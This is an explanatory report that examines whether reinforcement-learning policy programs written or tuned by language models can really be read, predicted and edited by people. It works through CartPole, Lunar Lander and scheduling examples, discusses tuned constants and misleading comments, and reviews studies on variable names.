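# Readability and human editing of policy programs written by language models

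## What is a policy program, and what would it mean to read or edit one?

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. The agent might be a game-playing program, a robot or the controller of a machine. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with such agents, the agent receives a number called the reward after each action. The return of a run of T steps is the sum of its rewards, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one, so that early reward counts for more. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high average return.

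Most researchers store the policy in the weights of a neural network, which makes it a neural policy. A policy program is the same kind of rule in the form of source code. CartPole, a standard exercise, shows the difference. A cart on a track carries a hinged pole, and at every step the policy receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right. Each step with the pole up earns one point, to a maximum of 500. The following program, with plain names in place of the original symbols, earns all 500:

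```
if -0.16 - 0.31*cart_position - 2.1*cart_velocity
         - 6.6*pole_angle - 2.3*pole_velocity > 0:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

It comes from *DiPRL*, by Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), who found it with a gradient-based training method rather than a language model. They also trained a neural policy on CartPole with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and it too scored 500 in each of three runs. The network receives the same four numbers but passes them through layers of multiplications and sums, and no single weight stands for anything a reader could name.

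The gap in size between policy programs and neural networks is larger for harder tasks. In Lunar Lander, a small craft has to touch down softly on a pad. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a PPO network with two hidden layers of 512 units and 269,829 parameters for this task in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*. Their policy program for the same task fits on a page, including comments.

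### Languages and test worlds

Some policy programs are ordinary Python. Others use a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one task, with its own actions and tests. In the DiPRL language, a program is either an action or a statement of the form "if condition then action else program", where the condition compares a weighted sum of the observations with zero. The language has no loops.

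The studies with human readers repeatedly use two test worlds. In one, a robot called Karel moves around a walled grid. Karel was created to teach programming to beginners. The robot can step forward, turn left or right, pick up a marker and put one down. Its sensors report only whether the cells ahead and to the sides are clear and whether its own cell holds a marker. The Karel language adds "if", "while" and "repeat", so a program might tell the robot to move while the front is clear and then put down a marker. Such a program reads almost like English, but loops take effort to follow because the reader has to trace the robot's moves mentally to find out where it stops.

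MicroRTS is a simplified real-time strategy game built for research. Two players each start with a base and a few workers on a small grid map. Workers gather resources and build barracks. Bases and barracks produce more units, and a player wins by destroying everything the opponent owns. The players don't take turns, and each commands all their units at once. A policy program for MicroRTS typically loops over the player's units and tries a list of commands on each (harvest, build, train, attack the nearest enemy). Earlier commands take precedence over later ones, so the order of the lines is part of the strategy, which is easy to overlook on a first reading.

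### How a language model produces a policy program

The simplest way to get a policy program is to give a model a single prompt describing the task, the observations and the permitted actions, and have it reply with a function. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) does this for two grid games in which ten agents all run the same Python policy. A syntax check blocks dangerous operations, a 50-step trial run catches crashes, and a failing program goes back to the model with its error message for up to three attempts.

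The first program a language model writes can perform poorly. In Cleanup, a game in which some agents have to clear a polluted river before apples grow for anyone, the programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from a single prompt earned an average reward of −1.01 per step for the whole group, with individual results between −7.90 and 0.93. Gallego then had the model revise its code over three rounds, each time giving it the previous code, its score and measures such as the equality of the agents' rewards. The average rose to 1.37.

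Evolutionary search replaces this single line of revisions with a population of programs. It repeatedly keeps the best-scoring programs and has the language model write variants of them. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compares a single prompt, repeated revision of one candidate, and AlphaEvolve, the company's large evolutionary system. In a repeated form of Leduc poker, a two-player game with six cards, the average loss against a near-optimal opponent fell from 19.6 with a single prompt to 9.8 with revision and 4.4 with AlphaEvolve. But in repeated rock-paper-scissors, the best variant of simple revision had a much higher overall score than AlphaEvolve (122.1 against 25.4), although AlphaEvolve's policies were harder to exploit.

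The third route is a coding agent, a language model that edits files, runs them and revises them over many steps. In Gallego's loop, a fixed script determines what the model sees between rounds. A coding agent can choose its own tests, open its own logs and split a policy across several files, so the finished program may contain traces of a long working session.

All of these routes use the return or a similar score to guide revisions, and none selects directly for readability. Readability comes from the language model's tendencies and the wording of the prompt. For instance, Hennes and colleagues describe an optional instruction to produce self-explaining code with detailed comments.

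### One turn of the MLES loop

MLES, Hu and colleagues' system from the Lunar Lander example, is an evolutionary search whose language model takes images as well as text. Each member of its pool consists of Python code, a one-sentence summary of the design idea (the "thought"), a score, and evidence of how the program behaved. On Lunar Lander, the evidence is a single image that overlays transparent frames taken at fixed intervals, so the craft's path and tilt are visible at a glance.

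The search begins with a seed program that the researchers supplied and keeps a pool of 16 programs. At each step it draws parents from the pool at random, favouring those ranked higher. The chance of drawing the program at rank r is proportional to e^(−c·r), where c is a constant. The search then builds a prompt from the parents' code and thoughts. With two of the four prompt types, the model must write a program of a different form. With the other two, it also receives the image and must describe what happened, explain the weakness, and then either revise the logic or retune the parameters. The model, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments, returns a new thought and a new program.

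An evaluator runs the new program on five training landings and computes

score = 0.6 · R/200 + 0.2 · (1 − min(C/100, 1)) + 0.2 · S,

where R is the mean return, C the mean fuel consumption and S the share of successful landings. The system makes an image of the new program's behaviour, adds the program to the pool and keeps the 16 best. The search stops after 2,000 calls to the model.

On the training landings, the seed program scored 0.629, PPO scored 1.032, and the best evolved programs averaged 1.090 over five runs. On ten test landings, the evolved programs fell to 0.819, slightly below PPO at 0.846. Most of the improvement came from the two prompts that show the model how the parent program behaved. When Hu and colleagues removed both, the search finished at 0.629, the same score as the seed program.

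### Reading, predicting and editing

The word "interpretable" covers several properties that need separate tests. Readability is how easily a person can follow the program's text. Predictability is how accurately someone who has read the program can say what it will do in a given situation. Editability is how reliably a person can make an intended change to the program's behaviour without causing other changes. Readability depends on the text, but behaviour depends as much on the environment, which a reader of the code does not see.

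The seed program that Hu and colleagues gave MLES for CartPole is about as readable as code can be:

```
signal = 4.0 * pole_angle + 2.0 * pole_velocity
if signal > 0:
    push right
else:
    push left
```

A reader can work out the program's next push from the code, but not what will happen over the few hundred steps after it. If the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and swings back at 0.08 radians per second, the signal is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, so the program pushes the cart right. The program ignores the cart's position, and a run ends when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track. A reader cannot tell from the code whether or when that will happen from a given start. Nor could a reader tell that the program would last 327.9 out of 500 steps on average over ten deliberately difficult starts.

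Editing is even harder, because a reader can understand every line of the seed program and still get an edit wrong. Suppose a user sees the cart run off the right-hand end and wants to stop it. The obvious edit, subtracting the cart's position from the signal so that a cart far to the right is pushed left, makes matters worse. A push to the left moves the cart out from under the pole, the pole tips to the right, and the cart has to move further right to get back under it. To bring the cart back, the policy must first push it right so that the pole leans left, then follow the pole. The cart's position and velocity therefore need the same sign as the pole's angle. They have the same sign in the DiPRL program above and in the main formula of the best program that MLES evolved for this task. The MLES program works against the cart's position only near the edge of the track.

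Editability matters because it would let people correct an agent's behaviour after seeing it go wrong. For MLES, Hu and colleagues propose that an expert rewrite the faulty block by hand and put the program back into the pool for further search, but they did not test this.

### The claim and the evidence so far

This report examines the claim that a policy written as code is interpretable because a person can read it, and that people can therefore foresee and correct its behaviour in ways that a neural policy does not allow. Hennes and colleagues state the first part strongly, calling their code policies "inherently interpretable". One of their three research questions is whether these policies are demonstrably more interpretable than neural ones.

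They base their answer on their own reading of two programs, the best rock-paper-scissors player and the best poker player. They explain how each program works and conclude that its reasoning is transparent. They did not measure how well any reader understood the programs, or compare their reading with a similar reading of a neural policy. This is some evidence that experts who know the system can explain its best programs, but it falls well short of demonstrating that the programs' reasoning is transparent.

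The rock-paper-scissors program's moves are hard to predict even for a reader who understands its text. The program runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next move. After each round, it multiplies every predictor's score by 0.985 and adds one point if the prediction was right. It then weights each predictor's vote by the fifth power of its score. Once the scores have settled, a predictor that is always right has 243 times the vote of one that is right a third of the time. The comments explain all of this clearly, but to predict the program's next throw, a reader would have to track 32 scores and a large set of move counts through a match of up to 1,000 rounds, and the program breaks some ties at random.

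The listing also contains an error in the component that Hennes and colleagues describe as the program's most advanced, which is meant to infer how the opponent is predicting the agent. The component chooses among five tables of the agent's own past moves, but it looks up one of them with a key in the wrong format. Whenever it chooses that table, it silently makes no prediction. The paper does not mention this. The poker program opens with a description of a strategy built around a single "bravery" parameter, but the set-up code does not create that parameter, and the method that is supposed to adapt it only assigns the players' seats.

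Hu and colleagues showed MLES programs to 20 graduate students with a computer science background, who said they could understand the code and found the comments particularly helpful. The paper does not report testing whether the students could predict what a program would do or repair it, so we do not know how accurate their understanding was.

In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) describe their factory-scheduling policies as "human-readable and editable". They found these policies by local search, without a language model. They support the description with a sample program, the simplicity of its linear conditions, and an explanation they had ChatGPT-4.1 write. The main text reports no trial with human readers, and the plans for future work do not include one. They concede that large programs are hard for people to understand, and they limit the depth of their own to four.

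*DiPRL*, which the same three authors published in the same month as the scheduling paper (May 2026), is more direct about what is missing. Hu and colleagues write that it is important to verify whether such programs improve interpretability, and they leave the human evaluation to future work. They also warn that users may trust a policy too much because its syntax is readable, even when no one has validated its behaviour.

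## What do the numeric constants in a generated policy do?

The best Lunar Lander program Hu and colleagues published from their MLES search has fewer than twenty lines of logic and fourteen tuned numbers. A programmer can follow the logic in a few minutes, but the numbers take longer to understand because each one's effect depends on the others and on the game's physics.

### The Lunar Lander program

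The craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad at position (0, 0). Gymnasium's current documentation for *Lunar Lander* lists four actions: do nothing, fire the left orientation engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right orientation engine. An engine is either off or at full power. Fifty times a second, the policy receives eight numbers (horizontal position, height, horizontal and vertical speed, angle, spin, and a contact reading for each leg) and picks an action. A positive angle means the craft leans left, and a negative vertical speed means it is falling.

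With plain names and without its comments, the program is:

```
target_angle  = 0.5*x + 0.5*x_speed, kept between -0.6 and 0.6
target_height = 0.3*|x| + 0.7*y_speed^2

angle_term  = 1.6*(target_angle - angle) - 1.2*spin
height_term = 1.3*(target_height - y) - 0.4*y_speed

if a leg touches the ground:
    angle_term  = 0
    height_term = height_term - 0.4*y_speed

if height_term > |angle_term| and height_term > 0.10:
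    fire main engine
else if angle_term < -0.15:
    fire right engine
else if angle_term > 0.15:
    fire left engine
else:
    do nothing
```

The main engine pushes along the craft's axis, so a craft to the right of the pad has to lean left for the engine to push it back. At x = 0.4 with no sideways speed, the target angle is 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. If the craft is already drifting towards the pad, its speed has the opposite sign to its position, which reduces the target angle. The limit of 0.6 applies only when position and speed add up to more than 1.2, which requires the craft to be far from the pad and still moving away.

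One part of the target height keeps the craft higher when it is off to the side, so that it descends along a slope, and another part grows with the square of the falling speed.

Each correction term multiplies an error by a constant, which engineers call a gain, and subtracts a multiple of a speed. In the angle term, subtracting a multiple of the spin speed keeps the craft from swinging past its target. In the height term, the vertical speed is negative during a fall, so subtracting it raises the term. A high value of the height term means the craft is too low or falling too fast.

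The main engine fires only if the height term exceeds both 0.10 and the size of the angle term. Otherwise, a side engine fires if the angle term is more than 0.15 from zero. Once a leg touches the ground, the program stops correcting the angle and doubles its reaction to vertical speed.

### Where the constants came from

The opening lines of the seed program, including the comments, match a hand-written pilot in *lunar_lander.py*, the file that defines the game in Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor. The seed has thirteen constants, counting upper and lower limits separately and excluding zeros and the exponent.

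| Role of the constant | Seed program | MLES program |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position, in target angle | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Horizontal speed, in target angle | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Limits on target angle | ±0.4 | ±0.6 |
| Distance from pad, in target height | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Squared vertical speed, in target height | none | 0.7 |
| Gain on angle error | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Gain on spin | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Gain on height error | 0.5 | 1.3 |
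| Gain on vertical speed | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gain on vertical speed after contact | 0.5 (replaces the height term) | 0.4 (added to the height term) |
| Main engine threshold | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Side engine thresholds | ±0.05 | ±0.15 |

Only one value from the seed program stayed the same. The structure changed in two places, the squared speed and the contact rule, and the rest of the program differs from the seed only in its numbers.

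Comparing the columns row by row is misleading because the constants work together. The tripled side engine threshold alone would make the MLES program correct a tilt later, but the gain on the angle error also more than tripled. These changes almost cancel when the craft has no spin. The seed program then fires a side engine when the angle is off by 0.05/0.5 = 0.10 radians, and the MLES program does so at 0.15/1.6 = 0.094 radians. When the craft has no angle error, the MLES program does react later, at a spin reading of 0.125 instead of the seed program's 0.05.

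Some of the constants matter only relative to one another. Doubling the five gains and the three thresholds together changes none of the actions, because the program only compares the two terms with each other and with the thresholds.

### One state worked by hand

Suppose x = 0.2, y = 0.5, the vertical speed is −0.5, and the horizontal speed, angle and spin are all zero, with no leg on the ground. These readings are not in metres or in metres per second. According to the scaling in *lunar_lander.py*, the craft is upright above the right-hand edge of the pad, 3.3 of the simulator's length units up, and falling at 3.75 units per second. The program computes:

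```
target_angle  = 0.5*0.2                     =  0.10
angle_term    = 1.6*0.10                    =  0.16
target_height = 0.3*0.2 + 0.7*0.25          =  0.235
height_term   = 1.3*(0.235 - 0.5) + 0.4*0.5 = -0.1445
```

The height term is negative, so the main engine stays off. The angle term just exceeds 0.15, so the left engine fires and tips the craft to the left.

Suppose a user thinks the craft brakes too late and makes the obvious edit, raising the constant on squared falling speed from 0.7 to 1.5. The target height becomes 0.435 and the height term 0.1155. That is above the main engine's threshold of 0.10 but still below the angle term of 0.16, so the left engine fires as before. In this state, the constant has to exceed about 1.64 before the action changes. If the user instead kept 1.5 and cut the gain on the angle error from 1.6 to 1.1, the angle term would drop to 0.11 and the main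 engine would fire. The gain on the angle error therefore affects when the craft brakes, even though it appears only in the formula for tilt.

The edit has an effect, but not in the state that the user checked. Gravity adds about 0.027 to the falling-speed reading at every step. One step after that state, the edited program's height term is about 0.20, and the main engine fires. By the same rough calculation, the published program would fire the engine after about five steps. From this starting point, more than doubling the constant makes braking start less than a tenth of a second earlier.

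The distance a craft needs to stop gives a way to judge whether 0.7 or 1.5 is reasonable, because it grows with the square of the craft's speed, like this part of the formula. The engine power, craft size and gravity in *lunar_lander.py* imply that the main engine slows a fall by about 7.5 length units per second squared. In the program's scaled readings, the stopping distance is then about 0.56 times the squared speed. So 0.7 allows for about 1.25 times the stopping distance, and 1.5 allows for more than 2.5 times. The only explanation in the published comment on this line is "hover stabilizing", so it is unclear whether the value came from such reasoning or from trial and error.

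### Why language models guess constants poorly

The right value for a constant like 0.7 depends on engine power, mass and scaling. Hu and colleagues gave their model a task description that defines a safe landing in words and includes none of these figures. A model can still write a sensible formula, because the idea of leaning towards the pad applies to any lander, but it has to base the numbers on typical values or on feedback from test runs.

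Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, give another reason: language models produce text in fragments called tokens and were not designed for decimal arithmetic. A slightly wrong number does little harm in most prose but can make a controlled system unstable.

Models also fall back on familiar values. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) measured this in code for graphics processors. For two common operations, the model kept giving the same settings (256 threads, tiles of 32 by 32 by 32) as the size of the input changed, even though the prompt included that size. When the researchers held the algorithm fixed and tried other settings by hand, the model's choices were competitive mainly for medium-sized inputs. For other sizes, they made the code up to 1.76 times slower. Models may well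 choose a policy's constants in the same way, though this experiment does not test that.

Feedback helps language models tune the constants. When Hu and colleagues removed only the MLES prompt for retuning parameters, the average training score fell from 1.090 to 1.020. But every new set of constants requires a call to the language model, and an ordinary numerical optimiser can try hundreds of sets in the time that takes.

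### Structure from the model, numbers from an optimiser

In Bosio and colleagues' method, the language model writes a policy in Python, numbers included. A script then finds the numbers in the text and replaces them with placeholders (`params[0]`, `params[1]` and so on). An optimiser changes the values slightly at random, runs the policy in a simulator, keeps the new values if the return is higher, and repeats this for 100 rounds. The program then enters the pool with the score it earned after tuning. Two programs that differ only in their numbers count as the same program, so the model's later prompts contain different structures rather than different settings of one structure.

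They compared this with the same search without tuning on five simulated tasks, giving both versions the same amount of time:

| Task | Return with the model's numbers | Return with tuned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 533 | 591 |
| Ball in cup | 575 | 755 |
| Cheetah (two-legged runner) | 159.1 | 252 |
| Quadruped (four-legged walker) | 62.1 | 181.3 |
| Unitree A1 (four-legged robot) | 33.8 | 152.5 |

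The gain is 11 per cent on the pendulum, which has one motor, and more than fourfold on the A1, which has twelve. The table gives one figure per policy and no spread between runs. The language model was small, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, so these results alone don't show how well a stronger model would guess the constants.

Gallego (2026), in *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization*, finds a similar gap with newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash. In his system, the model writes a program with placeholders for the numbers and lists a lower bound, an upper bound, a type (such as whole number) and a suggested value for each. The optimiser CMA-ES starts from the suggested values and tunes them within the bounds.

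Gallego also explains why bad guesses do more damage than a low score. Let f(τ, θ) be the score of a program with structure τ and numbers θ, let θ̄ be the model's own guess, and let F(τ) be the best score that any numbers can give that structure. The loss from guessing is

Δ(τ) = F(τ) − f(τ, θ̄).

A search without tuning compares structures only by f(τ, θ̄), their scores with guessed constants. It will prefer a worse structure whenever the better one's loss from guessing exceeds the worse one's by more than the difference between their best scores. Gallego calls this parametric aliasing. In the hardest version of the game Cleanup, the policy with the worst score under guessed constants (−0.10) had the best score after tuning (0.582), so its Δ was 0.682. The search without tuning discarded this policy. Gallego reports that search's score as 0.34 in his results table but 0.480 in his discussion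 of the case, both below the tuned policy's score.

The prompts leave out the function that scores the programs, which makes guessing the numbers unnecessarily hard. Tuning also helps less when the search for structures is better. With a more elaborate method of revising programs, it added about 5 to 10 per cent instead of 10 to 20. Tuning made little or no difference where a structure worked well with its default numbers.

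Separating the constants from the structure also allows a policy to keep its structure when the environment changes. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), changed physics caused the Flappy Bird programs to fail in five cases, and refitting only the constants restored full survival in three of them.

### Numbers without reasons

Programmers call a number in code a magic constant if it is neither named nor justified. The seed program for Lunar Lander limits the target angle to 0.4, with a comment that more than 0.4 radians (22 degrees) is bad. This justification is weak, but it includes a unit and a reason that a reader can dispute. The limit in the MLES program is 0.6, and the only explanation is a comment that the bounds are slightly wider.

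When a numerical optimiser tunes a constant, it keeps a value because the return went up on the training runs. The value may reflect the physics of the task, compensate for another badly chosen constant, or exploit a quirk of the simulator, and the code looks the same in all three cases.

Bosio and colleagues describe their tuned programs as easy to read, edit and debug, and the ones they print are short. Their pendulum policy supports this to some extent. It pushes in the direction of the swing until the pendulum is within π/6.512 (about 0.48) radians of upright, then switches to balancing. The task gives a point for every step within 0.5 radians of upright, so a reader who knows the reward can work out a plausible reason for switching there.

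In Bosio and colleagues' ball-in-cup policy, one of the two "if" statements tests whether an absolute difference is greater than −12.071, and the other tests whether an absolute difference is greater than −7.763. An absolute value is never negative, so both tests always pass, and the policy is effectively a formula without conditions. The quadruped policy has three branches that seem to respond to how upright the robot is. The first applies whenever the uprightness reading is below 1.131. If that reading cannot exceed 1, as is usual for such a measure, the other two branches never run, and the 24 numbers in them have no effect. Bosio and colleagues note that knowing the bounds of the variables would allow further simplification. Without that simplification, a reader will get a false idea of what the robot reacts to.

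The simplest way to make tuned constants easier to judge is to name them. In *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026), the `SpeedControl` module has a trainable constant named `target_speed`, initially 0.6. Between revisions of the structure, a fit to demonstrations sets its value. Because of the name, a reader can at least ask whether 0.6 is a sensible speed. In the A1 policy of Bosio and colleagues, only one of the tuned numbers has a name (`balance_factor = 17.69`).

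Tuning can make a constant's name wrong. Suppose a controller pushes a car in proportion to the gap between the target speed and the actual speed. Because of drag, the car settles below the target. If the best actual speed is 0.6, an optimiser will therefore raise `target_speed` above 0.6, and the constant will no longer be the speed the car is meant to reach.

Units let a reader compare a value with something outside the program. The Lunar Lander readings use several scales: a horizontal position of 1 is 10 length units, a height of 1 is 6.67, and the spin reading is 0.4 times the spin in radians per second. Converting them once at the top of the program would have made the 0.7 recognisable as a braking distance.

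Giving each constant a range catches another kind of error. Gallego introduced his list of bounds for the optimiser, but it would also serve as documentation. A lower bound of zero on the two ball-in-cup thresholds would have ruled out their values of −12.071 and −7.763.

A sensitivity test measures how much a constant affects the return. The tester changes the constant by, for example, 20 per cent in each direction, runs many landings and records the return. If the return barely changes, the constant may have no effect, like those in the quadruped's unused branches. Testing one constant at a time can mislead, because raising a gain alone may ruin a landing even if raising it together with its threshold would change nothing. Constants that appear in the same comparison therefore need to be tested together.

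### Weighted sums and small neural networks

Names and units help less when a single condition adds up many quantities. When the target angle is within its limits, the Lunar Lander program's condition for firing the left engine multiplies out to

0.8·x + 0.8·x_speed − 1.6·angle − 1.2·spin > 0.15,

provided that the main engine is not firing and no leg is on the ground. A decision tree whose tests are weighted sums like this one is called an oblique decision tree. Each test has the form P·X + v ≤ 0, where X is the list of inputs, P a list of weights and v a constant. An ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time, for example whether the height is below 0.5.

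The factory-scheduling program that Hu and colleagues print as an example is a small oblique tree. Local search found its structure and an optimiser set its weights, without a language model. It chooses among three standard rules for deciding which job goes next:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
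    least operations remaining
else:
    shortest processing time
```

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure how evenly machine load, remaining job time and the shortest remaining operation times are balanced. If all five are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program picks the job with the most work remaining. If AM rises to 0.8, the first sum drops to −0.017, the second is 0.513, and the program switches to the job with the fewest operations left. But if ST is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the first sum is 0.351 and the program does not switch. Predicting what the program does when machines are free therefore requires the other four values.

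Hu and colleagues argue that linear conditions make it easy to see which inputs matter, since a reader can look at the weights. This works for a single condition if the inputs vary over similar ranges. When there are two conditions in a row, the second condition's weights have an effect only in states where the first condition's sum is zero or less, so the reader has to consider both conditions together.

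A small neural network presents nearly the same difficulty. In a ReLU network, the most common kind, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit with five inputs has six numbers, so two units have twelve, as many as the two conditions of the scheduling program. Once a reader knows which units are positive, the rest of the network reduces to one linear formula. A layer of n units therefore divides the possible inputs into at most 2ⁿ cases with one formula each, and a reader could write the network out as an oblique tree. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) notes that oblique trees with linear formulas at their ends are equivalent to programs in a commonly used policy language.

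The scheduling program still has some advantages over a two-unit network. Each of its three outcomes is a rule that factory staff already know, whereas a network would need nine more numbers to turn two hidden units into scores for three rules. A page of code is also easier to read than a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, but much of that advantage comes from size, and a policy program that chains dozens of weighted sums would lose it.

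The published Lunar Lander program behaves identically to its multiplied-out form but is easier to follow because it computes a target angle first. A pilot could judge whether a lean of 0.1 radians is sensible for a craft at the edge of the pad, but nobody could judge whether 0.8 is a sensible coefficient for x in the multiplied-out form.

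## Do names and comments in generated policies help the reader?

A person chose the name `angle_targ` for the target angle that makes the Lunar Lander program easy to follow. The original code also names three other intermediate results, `hover_targ`, `angle_todo` and `hover_todo`. All four names were already in the seed program, and at least `angle_targ` and `hover_targ` come from the hand-written pilot in *lunar_lander.py*. The search changed nearly every number in the program, but the best program it found has no new variable names.

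### Names inherited from the template

In *MLES*, the system's public code repository, QingL2000 tells anyone adding a new task to write a description of the task and a skeleton of the policy function. The skeleton sets the names of the function's inputs. In the MLES templates, it also includes a docstring, which is text at the top of a Python function that describes its inputs and outputs.

The Lunar Lander template puts all eight readings into a list called `s`, so the evolved program refers to the vertical speed as `s[3]` and the angle as `s[4]`. The docstring explains each index, but the program uses these indices eleven times, and each time the reader has to remember the meaning or look it up. The template also passes in the previous action and state. The program ignores both, but they remain in its header and docstring and could lead a reader to think the policy takes its last move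 into account.

The best CartPole program begins by unpacking the four readings into `x`, `x_dot`, `theta` and `theta_dot`, with a comment on each, and names its gains (`k_theta`, `k_x`). Its template also used `s`, but the CartPole seed program unpacked its readings into names and the Lunar Lander seed did not. So each evolved program has the style of its seed, but two programs are too few to show that the seed caused this. Hu and colleagues also ran the CartPole search without a seed and do not specify which run produced the printed program.

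*Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) warns of a similar influence in studies of how people choose names, where describing a scenario to participants may prime them to use the description's words. The researchers instead showed participants code with meaningless variable names and asked them to supply better ones. If templates influence language models in the same way, a researcher could get more readable policies by writing `vertical_speed` in the template.

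### Comments about an earlier version

The Lunar Lander program has 15 comments below its docstring, and 11 of them describe a change or an improvement, such as "slightly wider bounds", "more aggressive response" and "increased sensitivity". The model wrote them while revising a parent program, which the paper does not print. A reader who sees only the final program learns that a threshold is "slightly tighter" but not what it was before, or whether "tighter" means higher or lower.

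The seed program is the only earlier version available for comparison, and it supports some of these comments. The limits on the target angle are wider than in the seed, and the program reacts more to vertical speed after a leg touches down. But two comments describe increased sensitivity for the side engines, whose thresholds rose from 0.05 to 0.15. The program's one-sentence "thought" also describes "lowering the action thresholds", although all of them are higher than in the seed. Both statements could still be true relative to the unpublished parent, or a comment could have survived from an even earlier version.

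These descriptions helped the search. When Hu and colleagues left them out of the prompts, the average score fell by 4.75 per cent on Lunar Lander and 10.04 per cent on Car Racing. But a description that helps a model revise a program may not help a person understand the finished program.

The seed's comments gave reasons. For instance, a comment on the rule for a leg touching the ground explains that reducing the fall speed is "all we need after contact". None of the seed's comments remain in the best program.

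### Comments that contradict the code

The evolved program has a different comment on the same contact rule: "Maintain upright position priority". But the line it describes sets the angle term to zero, which stops the program from correcting a tilt.

The comments on the side engines contradict the program's own docstring. The docstring defines action 1 as the left engine, but the branch that returns action 1 has a comment about the right engine. The comment about the left engine is on the branch for the right one. The docstring follows Gymnasium's official list of actions, but the documentation of DI-engine, another reinforcement learning project, lists action 1 as the right engine.

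Both labels can make sense given the game's physics. When the craft is upright, the code in *lunar_lander.py* applies the force of action 1 about 0.4 length units to the right of the craft's centre and pushes the craft left, so the exhaust appears on the right. The official label in the docstring matches the direction of the push, while the comment matches the side the engine is on. A user who sees too much exhaust on the right and wants to raise that engine's threshold will find the correct line by following the comment but the wrong one by following the docstring.

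In Car Racing, the policy steers a car around a track using a small overhead image and the car's speed. The best MLES program completed every training track. It computes three masks, which mark the pixels of the track, the area off the track and the kerbs, but it uses only the track mask. The other two have clear names and comments, so a reader could easily conclude that the car reacts to kerbs.

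Another comment in this program reads "gradual increase on straights". The program adds 0.05 to the throttle but resets it to zero at every step, so once the car's speed reaches 1.0, the throttle on a straight is always 0.05. Hu and colleagues make a similar error in describing the policy. They write that it uses the car's speed to adjust the steering, but the steering depends only on the average position of the track pixels.

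The most serious mismatch is in the CartPole program, which has the best names of the three. A block labelled as a safety override has the comment "Strong correction if pole is tilted and still accelerating outward". With its constants filled in, the code is:

```
if |theta| > 0.15 and |theta_dot| > 0.4:
    if theta * theta_dot >= 0:
        control = control + 30
    else:
        control = control - 30
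```

A positive `control` pushes the cart right. Suppose the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole leans 0.16 radians to the left, falling further left at 0.5 radians per second. Both readings are negative. The main formula gives 60 × (−0.16) + 3.5 × 1.8 × (−0.5) = −12.75, which correctly pushes the cart left, under the pole. But the product of two negative numbers is positive, so the override adds 30. The total is 17.25, and the cart moves right, away from the falling pole. (A further term of ±0.6 for the previous action makes no difference.)

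The override works as described when the pole falls to the right. It also runs when the pole is swinging back towards upright, because the condition checks only the pole's speed, not its direction.

The program still balanced the pole for all 500 steps from each of ten difficult starts, presumably because the pole rarely tilts that far while moving that fast. Hu and colleagues cite the program's handling of edge cases as an improvement over the seed. Comments do not affect the score, so removing the false one would not have helped the program in the search.

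These three programs are too few to estimate how often comments in generated policies are false. But Hu and colleagues chose them as their best, and each contains at least one comment that misdescribes what the code does.

### Experiments on names

Software researchers have tested how much names matter, using human-written code rather than policy programs. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) asked nine professional developers to explain six Java functions from widely used libraries. They hid the functions' own names and removed the comments. Some readers saw the original variable names from the start. The others first saw single letters (a, b, c), then the real names in two stages. The table shows how long readers took to reach an answer.

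| What the function does | Original names from the start | Letters first |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses part of a list | 2.5–8 min | 7–19 min |
| Finds the first of several pieces of text | 2–7 min | 12.5–22 min |
| Extracts text between two tags | 6–15 min | 15–18 min |
| Repeats a text | 3.5–6.5 min | 5–11 min |
| Replaces several characters at once | 4.5–10 min, half of the answers wrong | 8–12 min, all correct |
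| Shortens a text by cutting its middle | one wrong answer, one reader gave up after 21 min | similar times, all correct |

The original names made a statistically significant difference in the first three functions. In the last two, they misled readers. The function that replaces characters has inputs called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Three of the four readers who saw these names from the start said within minutes that the function quite clearly replaced one piece of text with another, which was wrong, and two of them never changed their minds. In the function that shortens a text, a variable called `targetSting` (a misspelling of "target string") holds a number.

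Avidan and Feitelson did not pick these functions for their bad names and were surprised to find problems in half of them. Their results suggest that a misleading name can do more harm than a meaningless one, but the groups were very small. The readers who started with letters in place of names also saw the real names before they finished. They may have done better because they had to work through the code before they could guess an answer from the names.

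Readers judged the names of a function's inputs more helpful than the names of variables inside it in 79 per cent of cases. In MLES, the human-written template sets the input names, and the Lunar Lander template names its input `s`.

Larger studies support the claim that good names help readers find errors. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt had 72 professional C# developers look for defects in code that used letters, abbreviations or full words as names. The developers were slower with the shorter names. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, 88 Java developers found errors of meaning about 14 per cent faster with descriptive names. Descriptive names gave no advantage for syntax errors, which a reader can find without understanding the code, and no clear benefit to less experienced developers.

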